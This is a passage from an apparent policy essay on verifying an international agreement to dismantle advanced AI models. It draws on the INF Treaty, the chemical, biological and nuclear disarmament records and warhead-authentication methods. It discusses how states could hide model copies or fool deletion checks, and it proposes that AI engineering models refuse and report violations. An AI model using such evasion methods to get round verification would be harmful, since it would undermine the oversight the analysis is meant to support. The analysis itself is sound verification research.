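Inspectors therefore couldn't verify an end to research just by looking for chips. Scher suggests also reviewing the code of every training run on monitored clusters to catch undeclared methods. This would make it harder for a secret project to scale up a discovery, unless it had a large hidden cluster. Criminal penalties would discourage many researchers from joining secret research, and Scher guesses that total research effort might fall to 1–10% of its previous level.

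### Fewer witnesses as AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of the work at leading companies, and each task they take over can remove a potential witness. Scher observes that most AI research currently needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI can do the research. If automation cut a secret training project from 1,000 people to 50, the probability of a report within ten years would fall from 91% to 12%, based on the higher of Grimes's two values.

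Baker and colleagues expect that humans would still lead the organisations, build and maintain the data centres, and perhaps supervise the AI. They also suggest requiring AI models that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The owner could train this behaviour out of a model, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

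A secretly kept model makes this problem worse because it could do much of the research for its own successor. The five people needed to hide the drive might then form the core of a training project that would once have needed hundreds of people.

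## The record of missile and warhead elimination

The closest precedent for a rival giving up an advanced capability under inspection is the INF Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in December 1987. Although its inspectors were checking objects several metres long, one side left some of its missiles out of the count.

### Counting and destroying the missiles

The two sides exchanged inventories before they signed the treaty. An attached memorandum listed their missiles, launchers and support equipment as of 1 November 1987, with the bases and depots that held them. Richter's *Implementing the INF-Treaty* gives the original totals as 1,836 Soviet and 859 American missiles. An update in July 1988 changed them to 1,846 and 846, so even a count of large missiles needed correcting within months. The updated total, 2,692, is the number the two countries had destroyed by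 May 1991.

In July and August 1988, inspectors visited about 160 sites to check the inventories against what was there. They also recorded the length, width, height and weight of each type of missile, which later inspectors used to identify the missiles.

The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) set out how to destroy each type. Technicians sawed cruise missiles in half lengthwise and burned or blew up ballistic missiles. They cut at least 0.78 metres off the back of each SS-20 launch vehicle. Many of the cuts had to avoid the factory assembly joints, because cuts there would have been too easy to repair. Neither side could collect engineering data from a burning missile stage.

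Before each destruction, an inspector from the other side confirmed the type and number of the items. Lajoie, who attended the first destruction of an SS-20 as head of the American inspection agency, writes in *The INF Treaty* that the Soviet hosts had opened both ends of the missile's canister so that the Americans could measure what was inside.

The treaty also kept the two sides roughly level while they disarmed. After 29 months, neither could have intermediate-range missiles able to carry more than 200 warheads in total, and after three years neither could have any such missiles.

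### Factory gates and short-notice visits

Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check that production of the banned missiles had stopped. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a permitted intercontinental missile with a very similar second stage. The inspectors could not enter the plant. They checked departing vehicles large enough to hold a banned missile, and could look inside a missile canister eight times a year.

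This arrangement nearly broke down in March 1989, when Soviet officials refused to let the Americans X-ray three railcars because the two sides had not yet agreed that the scanner was ready for use. The US secretary of state complained to the Soviet foreign minister, and experts settled the dispute after five days of talks at the plant.

Each side also had a yearly quota of short-notice visits, which fell from 20 to 10, allowing a total of 185 visits over 13 years. Inspectors announced their arrival 16 hours ahead but named the site only after landing. The host then had one hour to stop any missiles from leaving the site and nine hours to bring the inspectors there.

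These visits covered only bases and support facilities listed in the inventory, including closed ones. Inspectors could therefore test whether the declaration was correct, but they had no right to search undeclared sites. The parties relied on satellites and spies to check whether the declaration was complete.

### What the parties kept

The INF Treaty did not require either side to destroy any nuclear warheads. Its protocol let each side remove the warhead and guidance parts before a missile reached the destruction site, and the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them afterwards. The United States rebuilt its Pershing II warheads as bombs for aircraft.

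This was still a reasonable bargain, because a warhead can't reach a distant target by itself. Replacing the missiles would have taken factories and test flights, which the other side had a fair chance of noticing. Later treaties continued to count missiles and bombers, partly because governments treated them as a reliable guide to a state's striking power (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*).

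Scrapping AI chips but letting the owner keep the model weights would be like scrapping missiles but leaving the warheads, though it would be a worse bargain. A warhead needs a delivery system that engineers have adapted to it, whereas a model can run on many kinds of AI chip with modest software changes. The owner could rent chips abroad or divert them from permitted work, and would need only a few for light use. Weights are also easier to maintain, since a stored file needs only an occasional fresh copy, while many warheads contain tritium, a radioactive gas that must be replenished because half of it decays about every 12 years.

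Code that survives without the weights is a less urgent problem, because the owner would have to retrain the model, which is much harder to hide than running it.

### The SS-23s in Eastern Europe

The Soviet inventory listed 239 SS-23s, a mobile missile at the short end of the banned range, and the Soviet Union destroyed the last of these in October 1989. The inventory omitted another 72, or 23% of the 311 SS-23s now known. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997), Moscow had transferred these missiles to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany, 24 to each, two years before signing the treaty.

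No INF inspector found the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had transferred to East Germany. On 7 March 1990, the Roanoke Times' *Soviet-Made Rockets May Violate Pact* (1990) reported that an American military mission driving through East Germany had photographed what looked like a battalion of SS-23s with East German markings. Three weeks later, the newspaper reported that Soviet officials had confirmed the transfers after Washington questioned them following a story in the East German news. By then the INF Treaty was 27 months old, and the transfers had taken place more than four years earlier.

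The discovery was largely luck, because East Germany and Czechoslovakia had just lost their communist governments. Hyde (1990), in *The SS-23 Issue*, argued that without this change the United States would have learned nothing. Hyde, a Republican on the House intelligence committee, was sceptical of arms control, but the missile counts support his argument. In 1988 the Pentagon could say only that there were more than 75 SS-23s. The Soviet Union first declared 200, then 239, and American analysts had no good estimate of their own to check either figure against.

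Moscow replied that it had broken no rule, because the transfers came before the signing and the three allies were not parties to the treaty. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith. Bulgaria destroyed the last of the missiles in October 2002, more than twelve years after they were discovered.

A state could evade a dismantlement agreement by giving copies of a model to an ally or a foreign cloud company before it signed. The agreement should bind allies and require each side to declare its past transfers. Undeclared copies would still be hard to detect. A missing missile leaves a gap between the factory's records and the army's, but a model copied abroad would not, because the government still has the original.

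### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

The right to inspect under the INF Treaty expired on 31 May 2001, before the violation that ended the treaty. According to the American account, given in 2018 in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia probably began secret work on the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile, by the mid-2000s.

The INF Treaty allowed countries to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land to distances over 500 kilometres if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Russia first tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. Each kind of test looked permissible by itself, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

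According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the United States saw suspicious activity by 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and announced a violation in July 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* suggests the six-year delay may have occurred because intelligence analysts disagreed about the missile's range or because the early flights stayed within the limit.

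After the United States announced the violation, Russia denied that the missile existed until Washington published its designation in late 2017, then insisted that its range was less than 480 kilometres. Russia displayed the missile's canister in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because they couldn't determine the range from a canister. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019, eleven years after the first signs of a violation.

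Inspectors might have missed the 9M729 even if their inspection rights had continued, because short-notice visits excluded missile factories. An AI dismantlement agreement with exemptions could be evaded in the same way. A state could keep its old training data for the joint successor and its old code for an exempt military project, and later combine the two.

### Proving that a warhead is genuine

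If a treaty required states to destroy warheads, a state could cheat by handing over convincing fakes and keeping the real ones. Inspectors could detect a fake by examining its insides, but examining a real warhead this way would reveal its design. *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) reports that the fear of leaking secrets has prevented any practical use of warhead authentication for more than fifty years. US-Russian treaties have therefore counted warheads only indirectly, through the missiles and aircraft that carry them (Yan and Glaser, *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, 2015).

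Inspectors can check a few agreed attributes, such as whether an object contains at least a certain mass of plutonium, but a cheat then knows exactly what a fake must contain. Template matching is harder to fool, because it compares the radiation from each object with that from a reference warhead. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple American system that uses only 16 numbers. The Pantex weapons plant has used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium parts in their containers.

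Even 16 numbers may be secret, so engineers have tried to put the measurement behind an information barrier, a sealed device that analyses the data and shows only a green or red light. The owner has to trust that the device doesn't leak the data, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it. Kowitt and colleagues note that its chips may contain millions of parts about 50 nanometres wide, too small to check with X-ray imaging.

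Researchers built an information barrier without any digital electronics. It has about 500 ordinary components, each large enough to X-ray, and only 15 of them carry the sensitive signal. In tests it distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The researchers have not yet worked out how rivals would certify the parts or check the attached detector and cables.

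### Comparing warheads without measuring them

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An earlier paper by the same three, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, explains the idea with marbles.

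Suppose an owner wants to prove that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. For each of ten pairs of buckets, the owner picks a random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. The inspector chooses nine pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. The owner then pours one bag into each bucket of the last pair. If both buckets then hold 365 marbles, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but the inspector can't tell whether each held 25 or 250.

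The method for warheads uses neutrons instead of marbles. A beam passes through the object, and each detector behind it counts the neutrons that get through. Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 1,200 per detector. If the owner knows that a genuine warhead lets 500 neutrons through to one detector, the owner secretly preloads that detector with 700. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to about 1,200, the same count that a detector with no preload would record if nothing blocked the beam, so the inspectors learn nothing about the design. A fake that lets 600 through to that detector brings its total to 1,300 and fails.

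The owner could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the inspectors decide at the last moment which set of detectors goes with which object, and one of the objects is the reference warhead. Suppose there are n objects in all. The cheat's best plan is to present n − 1 fakes with n − 1 sets of detectors to match, plus one honest set for the reference. This works if the honest set happens to go to the reference, or if the test overlooks a mismatch, which has a probability of at most β. The probability of escaping is then at most

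1/n + β × (1 − 1/n)

With ten objects and a β of 0.1, this is 19%. After three independent rounds it is 0.7%.

In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the method with aluminium and steel cubes in place of warheads. Their detectors contained droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them, so they had no electronics to tamper with. The researchers could confirm a matching pattern of cubes and recognise patterns that differed significantly.

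The proposal's weak point is the reference warhead. A panel at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, reviewed the proposal in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) and pointed out that all the objects could match and still be empty containers. Somebody has to establish by other means that the reference is real, for example by taking it from a deployed missile that the inspectors pick at random. The panel thought the inspectors' last-minute choice was among the most valuable parts of the idea, and it works with other kinds of measurement too.

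### Confirming that a deleted file was the real model

An owner could also pass off a weaker model as the real one and delete that instead. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) calls for a kind of physical hash, a measurement that is unique to one warhead design but reveals nothing sensitive. Files are easier to compare than warheads because ordinary hash functions already do this for them. If inspectors have the hash of the real weights, a sealed computer can hash the file the owner presents and report only whether the two hashes match.

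The inspectors still need a genuine reference for comparison. A model in everyday use would be the equivalent of a warhead taken from a randomly chosen missile.

1. Inspectors send questions through the channels that ordinary users have, without identifying themselves, and keep the answers.
2. The owner loads the file it intends to delete into the sealed computer, which records the file's hash.
3. The sealed computer answers the same questions with that file, under the same settings, and reports only whether the answers match.
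4. The owner deletes the file with that hash while the inspectors watch.

This check depends on the model's answers being exactly repeatable, which engineers are close to achieving. A substitute model that chose the same token as the real one 90% of the time would have a 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 10⁻⁴⁶, of reproducing a 1,000-token answer. One that agreed 99% of the time would succeed about once in 23,000 tries, so a few answers would expose it. The owner must not be able to recognise the inspectors' questions, or it could send them to the substitute from the start. The check is much harder for a secret military model, because inspectors can't pose as its users.

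The sealed computer has the same weakness as a digital information barrier. Kowitt and colleagues mention a proposal to use 1980s computers, whose parts are large enough to inspect. But at 100 kilobytes a second, one would need almost eight months to hash a two-terabyte model. Several modern computers that check one another, as in Cankaya's scheme for re-running work, would be more practical. A cryptographic zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace these computers. But Marleau and colleagues estimated that a proof about a single hash might take hours or days, and a model with a trillion weights does about two trillion operations for every token.

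Even a perfect check would reveal nothing about other copies. It would mainly help with the baseline declaration, by giving inspectors a confirmed hash they could use to recognise a surviving copy later.

### What carries over to chips and weights

| Method | For chips | For weights |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory and baseline inspection | Works at declared sites | Covers only the copies that the owner presents |
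| Prescribed destruction | Works | Removes one copy |
| Monitoring at factory gates | Works if inspectors also search people | Fails, because any computer can make a copy |
| Short-notice visits | Work, because racks are slow to move | Fail, because a copy can leave in minutes |
| Comparison with a reference | Easy, because most of the chips are on sale | Possible for a model in everyday use |

Most of the INF system would work for chips, with some changes for their size. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore any vehicle too small to hold a missile, but inspectors at a chip factory would have to check every bag, because a 30-centimetre silicon wafer holds about 60 unfinished chips the size of an H100. It is easier to confirm that a chip is genuine than that a warhead is, because inspectors can usually buy the same model and compare the two.

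A missile site was sealed an hour after it was named for inspection, which was too little time to hide a regiment's missiles. A two-terabyte file, however, can be sent elsewhere over a 100-gigabit-per-second link in under three minutes. Phased reductions also work only for chips, because two states could each retire a tenth of their chips at a time and remain evenly matched.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) recommends turning broad goals for AI into concrete claims that inspectors can check. The INF protocol did this well for missiles, since even hostile officials can agree on where a launch vehicle was cut. Parties to an AI agreement could write equally precise rules for shredding chips and wiping drives.

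Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is optimistic about verifying chips, provided that states prepare. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, which suggests that governments could also disclose the locations of data centres. Baker also found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, so rivals could start by inspecting a few data centres and add others as they gain experience. They should not copy the INF Treaty's 13-year limit on inspections, because a hidden copy of a model would still work after inspections ended.

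## The record of chemical, biological and nuclear disarmament

INF inspectors could visit only the sites on the other side's list. In other disarmament cases, inspectors have had to judge whether a country's list was complete, and they have been much worse at this than at supervising destruction.

### Chemical weapons, declared and undeclared

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose and requires members to declare their stocks and destroy them under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). On 7 July 2023, a plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared American munition. According to the OPCW (2023), this completed the destruction of all the stocks that members had declared, 72,304 tonnes since 1997. Eight states had declared these stocks, according to India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), and one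 of them has never let the OPCW name it.

Each state chose how to destroy its chemical weapons, usually by incinerating the chemicals or neutralising them with other chemicals. Inspectors studied each destruction plant's design before it opened and stayed on site while it ran. They checked the seals on containers, counted munitions as they arrived from storage, and took samples to confirm that the contents matched the state's declaration.

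This was a good test of whether the declarations were correct, but it did little to show that they were complete. The convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, but none did in the first 25 years. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stock of about 40,000 tonnes. Less than six months later, someone poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok nerve agent, a type Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied the accusation. The news site This is Beirut noted in its report on the 2023 milestone that some states are believed to keep secret reserves.

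### Syria before and after December 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and foreign ships took them abroad for destruction. The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported that a plant in Texas destroyed the last of them, 75 cylinders of hydrogen fluoride, about 18 months after the deadline. The OPCW's announcement that the destruction was complete covered only the weapons that Syria had declared.

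Inspectors doubted Syria's declaration of its chemical weapons almost from the start. They found traces of nerve agents where Syria had declared none, and from 2014 on they could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. In April 2017 an air attack with sarin killed more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. By then there was strong evidence of a hidden stock, but inspectors didn't know where the stock was.

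After President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, the new government arranged 32 visits by inspectors and gave them more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). In May 2026 an OPCW team found undeclared munitions, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta. Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria* (2026) says the OPCW disclosed the find on 26 May. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) says these were the first such weapons destroyed in Syria since 2014.

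The search continues. France told the UN Security Council in June that the discovery was only beginning to reveal the extent of the hidden programme. By October, Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents, according to the state news agency (Jeles, 2026, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*).

Libya had also made an incomplete declaration of its mustard gas in 2004. After Muammar Gaddafi's fall in 2011, the new government found mustard-filled shells that he had not declared. In both countries, what was missing came to light only after a change of government. The Syrian inspectors deserve credit for never certifying the declaration, but they had chemical traces and victims to justify their doubts. Inspectors looking for a hidden copy of an AI model would have neither kind of evidence while the copy stayed on a drive.

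### Reconstructing South Africa's uranium production

South Africa had built six nuclear bombs by November 1989, when its government decided to end the programme. Technicians melted down the uranium before the country accepted full IAEA inspections in September 1991. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* notes that South Africa's first declaration listed the uranium but did not mention the bombs. Kelley, a former IAEA weapons inspector, points out in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that the country had no duty to say where the uranium came from.

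Inspectors had to work out whether South Africa had declared all its highly enriched uranium, the material in its bombs. A single pilot plant had made it over about 15 years without international inspection. Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the form that bombs need. An enrichment plant separates it into a small amount of enriched product and a large amount of depleted waste, called tails. No uranium-235 disappears in the process, so the amount in a highly enriched product is approximately

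P ≈ (f − t) × T

where f is the share of uranium-235 in the natural uranium, t the share left in the tails, and T the weight of the tails.

*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) used mostly public figures to calculate how much uranium-235 South Africa had produced for weapons. The tails, the depleted uranium left over from enrichment, contained 0.456% uranium-235 on average, so the plant had extracted 2.55 kilograms of uranium-235 for each tonne of tails. Cochran attributed about 295 tonnes of tails to the production of weapons uranium, which means the plant had made about 750 kilograms of uranium-235 for weapons.

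The tails, or waste, were the weak point of this estimate. The operators had measured the valuable product precisely, but had never accurately weighed or analysed the tails, which were stored in about 600 cylinders. The share of uranium-235 in the tails was uncertain by 0.071 percentage points. Over all 371 tonnes, that is an uncertainty of 263 kilograms of uranium-235, or 526 kilograms at 95% confidence. Cochran assumes that each bomb needed up to 54 kilograms, so this calculation alone could not rule out a hidden stock big enough for nine bombs. The gap between the calculated and declared amounts was smaller, probably 88 to 105 kilograms, or about two bombs' worth. South Africa said that the missing uranium was in the tails.

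Inspectors therefore also worked out how much the plant could have produced. They compared its operating logs with its electricity use, its registers of feed and product, and records of which sections ran when. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by an American national laboratory, one inspector recalls recreating 15 years of operations with hand calculators. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that this work had greatly reduced the gap, and that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. It did not quantify the remaining uncertainty.

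The method depended on luck. The rules required operators to keep records for only five years, but the South Africans had kept many dating back to the mid-1970s. Inspectors also had to check that the records were genuine, so they took samples of the paper and ink to the FBI and other agencies, whose tests confirmed the records' dates.

IAEA inspectors did not find South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. In 1992 they visited an air force range in the Kalahari desert, where their hosts described a metal building as a store and workshop. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence of nuclear tests at the range and no evidence that the country's declaration was incomplete. South Africa had not carried out any tests there, but it had drilled two shafts for them.

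President F. W. de Klerk revealed that South Africa had built nuclear bombs on 24 March 1993, the day after officials finished destroying the programme's documents. Inspectors say they already suspected a weapons programme, because the country had far more highly enriched uranium than its research reactor needed. South Africa's declaration of its nuclear material seems to have been complete, and the government cooperated throughout, but the IAEA took until 2010 to conclude formally that the country had no undeclared nuclear material. VERTIC (2021), a verification organisation, calls the IAEA's work there the only practical attempt to establish how much bomb material an uninspected enrichment programme had produced.

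### Training logs and chip records

Inspectors could apply chip-hour accounting to past AI training in much the same way. They would use shipping records and data-centre logs to work out how many chip-hours a developer had, and training logs to work out how it had used them.

If a developer ran 100,000 H100s for a year, it would use 876 million chip-hours. Inspectors who could account for these to within 5% would still be unsure about roughly 44 million, enough for three training runs of GPT-4's size. The biggest errors would probably come from work that nobody thought worth recording carefully, as with the tails from South Africa's uranium enrichment. A developer has good reason to keep detailed logs of its main training run, but may know much less about abandoned experiments and idle machines.

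Inspectors can't date digital logs by their ink, but they could test them by repeating part of the training. If the developer has kept two successive checkpoints and the data it used between them, a sealed computer can check whether training the first checkpoint on that data produces the second. Faking a whole run would be laborious, although researchers have found ways to fool some early versions of this test. Electricity bills and chip makers' invoices are also useful, because other companies hold copies that the developer can't alter.

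The calculation could at best show that a state had declared every large model it trained, not how many copies existed. A kilogram of uranium can be in only one bomb, so the amount produced limits the number of bombs, but a model can be copied onto any number of drives after a single training run. Fine-tuning or distilling a model might also take so little computing that it would fall within the calculation's margin of error.

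The parties would need to agree early to preserve their logs. Later they would need to agree when to destroy them, because detailed logs would help anyone rebuild the model. In South Africa, after inspectors had finished checking the remaining weapons records, they trucked them into the desert and burned them. Kelley adds that the IAEA then lost its own files on the inspections, and shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008, so nobody could fully repeat the work today.

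### Iraq's unprovable disarmament

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors could go anywhere and question anyone. Some thought the work might take only 90 days.

Iraq's first nuclear declaration was a few paragraphs long and listed only what the IAEA already knew about. Within weeks, inspectors found undeclared facilities and tonnes of undeclared nuclear material. They knew where to look from American intelligence, and Kelley is almost certain that the IAEA's team would not have found the enrichment plants without it. In September 1991 inspectors seized reports describing the bomb programme, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for several days before letting them leave with the papers.

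The biological programme took longer to uncover. Iraq denied having made biological weapons until 1995, when inspectors confronted it with records showing that it had imported far more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could use. Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan that August, and Iraq released a large batch of documents it had withheld.

In the summer of 1991, Iraq secretly destroyed many of its missiles, chemical weapons and biological agents, along with many of the records, apparently to hide how large the programmes had been. The disarmament was real, but nobody outside the government witnessed it.

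Iraq later tried to prove that it had destroyed its biological weapons. It said it had made 8,500 litres of anthrax and destroyed all of it, but inspectors calculated from its imports that it could have made about three times as much. In early 2003 Iraqi workers dug up the remains of bombs designed to carry biological agents, and inspectors could account for 128 of the 157 that Iraq said it had destroyed at one site. Iraq also offered to measure the traces of anthrax in the soil where it said it had poured the liquid away. Hans Blix, who led the UN inspectors, told the Security Council that even a successful measurement would be open to interpretation.

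The inspectors had made matters worse by destroying evidence themselves. In their hurry to disable the nuclear programme, they wrecked centrifuge parts and blew up buildings before studying them properly. They later asked the Iraqis what had happened in one of those buildings, and the Iraqis replied that the inspectors must have known because they had blown it up.

In the last months before the invasion of March 2003, Iraq cooperated closely with the nuclear inspectors and let them search the files of its trading companies. The inspectors copied whole hard drives, recorded a digital fingerprint of each, and left a sealed duplicate with the Iraqis so that neither side could alter the data unnoticed. The files showed that aluminium tubes which the United States had linked to uranium enrichment were for rockets, and that some suspicious magnets were for loudspeakers. The United States and its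 allies invaded anyway, and their own search found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no active nuclear programme.

Over the following years, however, soldiers came across about 5,000 chemical munitions, all made before 1991. Iraq had probably lost track of many of them, so its declaration would have been incomplete even if every official had told the truth.

An honest party may therefore be unable to prove its innocence, and gaps in its records are weak evidence of guilt. Suppose that 95% of cheating states and 80% of honest states would have gaps like Iraq's. Someone who initially put the chance that Iraq was cheating at 50% should then have raised it only to 54% because of the gaps. Kelley describes how Washington instead pressed the nuclear inspectors to keep minor questions officially open.

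The parties to an AI agreement would have the same difficulty from the first day, because developers routinely delete checkpoints without witnesses, and a deleted file leaves even less evidence than anthrax in soil. They would have to accept that nobody can verify past deletions, and from then on prohibit deleting covered models without inspectors present.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. A state that suspected a violation could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the programme was inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to develop medicines.

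In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found the explanation plausible. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, independent researchers published a map showing that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, the organisation's deputy head, left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme. Russia has never opened its main military biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, so outsiders still can't tell whether all the work has stopped.

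Pasechnik's defection also gives a rough idea of how rarely such secrets get out. If 30,000 people knew what they were working on, one senior defector in the 14 years from 1975 corresponds to a yearly chance of about 2.4 in a million per person. This is below the lower of the two rates that Grimes estimated from exposed secrets. At that rate, the chance that one of five people guarding a drive for ten years would expose it is about 1 in 8,000. Soviet citizens could hardly travel abroad, and many Biopreparat staff knew only their own small part of the work, so an agreement that offered asylum and rewards should lead to more disclosures.

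President Richard Nixon ended the US biological weapons programme in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks without foreign inspectors. Alibek later said that Soviet officials had assumed the Americans were lying. They were mostly wrong, but in 1975 Senate investigators revealed that CIA staff had kept about 11 grams of a deadly shellfish toxin despite the president's order. An engineer at an AI company could also keep a model against orders, and the government might then sign a false declaration in good faith.

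### Drawings, papers and other things that can be copied

The closest nuclear counterpart to a model's weights is a bomb design. In late 2003 Libya revealed that it had a complete set of drawings for a nuclear weapon, which had come from Pakistan. Western intelligence agencies had not known about them. Two IAEA inspectors, one of them Kelley, had a day to study the drawings before the United States and Britain took them away. Kelley writes that it is impossible to say whether these were the only copies.

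The inspectors who burned South Africa's nuclear records could not rule out that other copies existed. South Africa also had a chemical and biological weapons programme, and no international inspectors checked that it had ended. In 1997, after arresting the programme's former head, Wouter Basson, police found trunks full of programme documents at an associate's home.

Verification can spread sensitive information. Iraq eventually gave inspectors a nuclear declaration hundreds of pages long, and the IAEA kept it confidential because parts of it could have helped others build a bomb. After the 2003 invasion, a US Army office put sections of a draft of the declaration on a public website. The IAEA asked the US government to take them down. Nobody knows how many people had already saved them.

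### How good is the record of detection?

| Case | What the state left out | What revealed it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, nuclear | Enrichment plants and bomb programme | Inspectors with American intelligence | Weeks to months |
| South Africa, nuclear | Its six dismantled bombs | The government's own announcement | 17 months |
| Iraq, biological | The whole programme | Import records, then papers released after a defection | 4 years |
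| Libya, chemical | Mustard-filled shells | A change of government | 7 years |
| Syria, chemical | Rockets, bombs and other munitions | A change of government | More than 12 years |
| Soviet Union, biological | The whole programme | A defector | 14 years |

(The delay runs from the state's first declaration or, for the Soviet Union, from the start of the ban.)

Routine inspections of declared sites exposed none of these omissions. Inspectors did find Iraq's nuclear programme, but they had powers that only a defeated country would accept.

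Baker finds a more encouraging record in nuclear arms control. The strongest widely used systems are the IAEA's inspections under the Additional Protocol, the later US-Russian missile treaties, and the sensor network that monitors for nuclear tests. They have had no known major failures, and they detected the few known attempts at serious violations. Baker acknowledges that weaker predecessors failed, most notably the IAEA's earlier inspections, which repeatedly missed undeclared facilities.

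A perfect score in a few attempts doesn't prove much. If inspectors have detected all of n violations, the highest rate of missed violations that is still consistent with this record, at 95% confidence, is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For three violations this is 63%, and for five it is 45%. Even these figures assume that the known attempts are a fair sample of all attempts, which they can't be, because undetected violations are missing from the count. Several of the secrets in the table came out only when a government fell, as did the SS-23 missiles in East Germany. Neither the US nor the Russian government has fallen since 1991, so anything either had hidden from the other would probably still be hidden.

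States can also avoid the strongest inspections. North Korea expelled its inspectors and left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The states that remain under the strictest rules may be mostly those that never intended to cheat. Strict inspections may also have deterred some states that did intend to cheat, but no one can separate the two effects using the existing record.

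The definition of a "major" failure matters even more for AI. In 2014, kilograms of undeclared uranium compounds turned up in the Iraqi city of Mosul, about two years after the IAEA had concluded that Iraq had no undeclared nuclear material. This was not a major failure, because nobody could make a bomb from that material without large plants that inspectors had a good chance of finding. Baker's finding is therefore encouraging for chips, but we can infer little from it about model weights, because overlooking a single drive would be a major failure.

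## Would one hidden copy matter against a stronger joint system?

The harm an overlooked drive could do depends on how its owner could use the model stored on it. No state has ever kept an advanced model after a rival gave up its own, so strategists must rely on reasoning and rough numbers. A stored model doesn't improve, while the joint successor does and runs on far more chips, but doing damage can take fewer resources than preventing it. The owner might also use the copy to build a better model, extract concessions, or take the lead if the joint system failed.

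### 10,000 hidden chips against five million

A single server can run one copy of a top open model, whose weights take up about one terabyte. A server with eight Nvidia H200s, each with about the same computing power as an H100, has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory (141 per chip). The weights leave about 130 gigabytes free for the text the model is working on.

Inspectors could not fully rule out that a cheating power had hidden 10,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 1,250 copies of its model. With five million H100-equivalents, a joint successor could run 625,000 copies if it were the same size as the hidden model, or 62,500 if each copy needed ten times as many chips. It would therefore outnumber the hidden copies by 500 to one or 50 to one, and each of its copies would probably be more capable.

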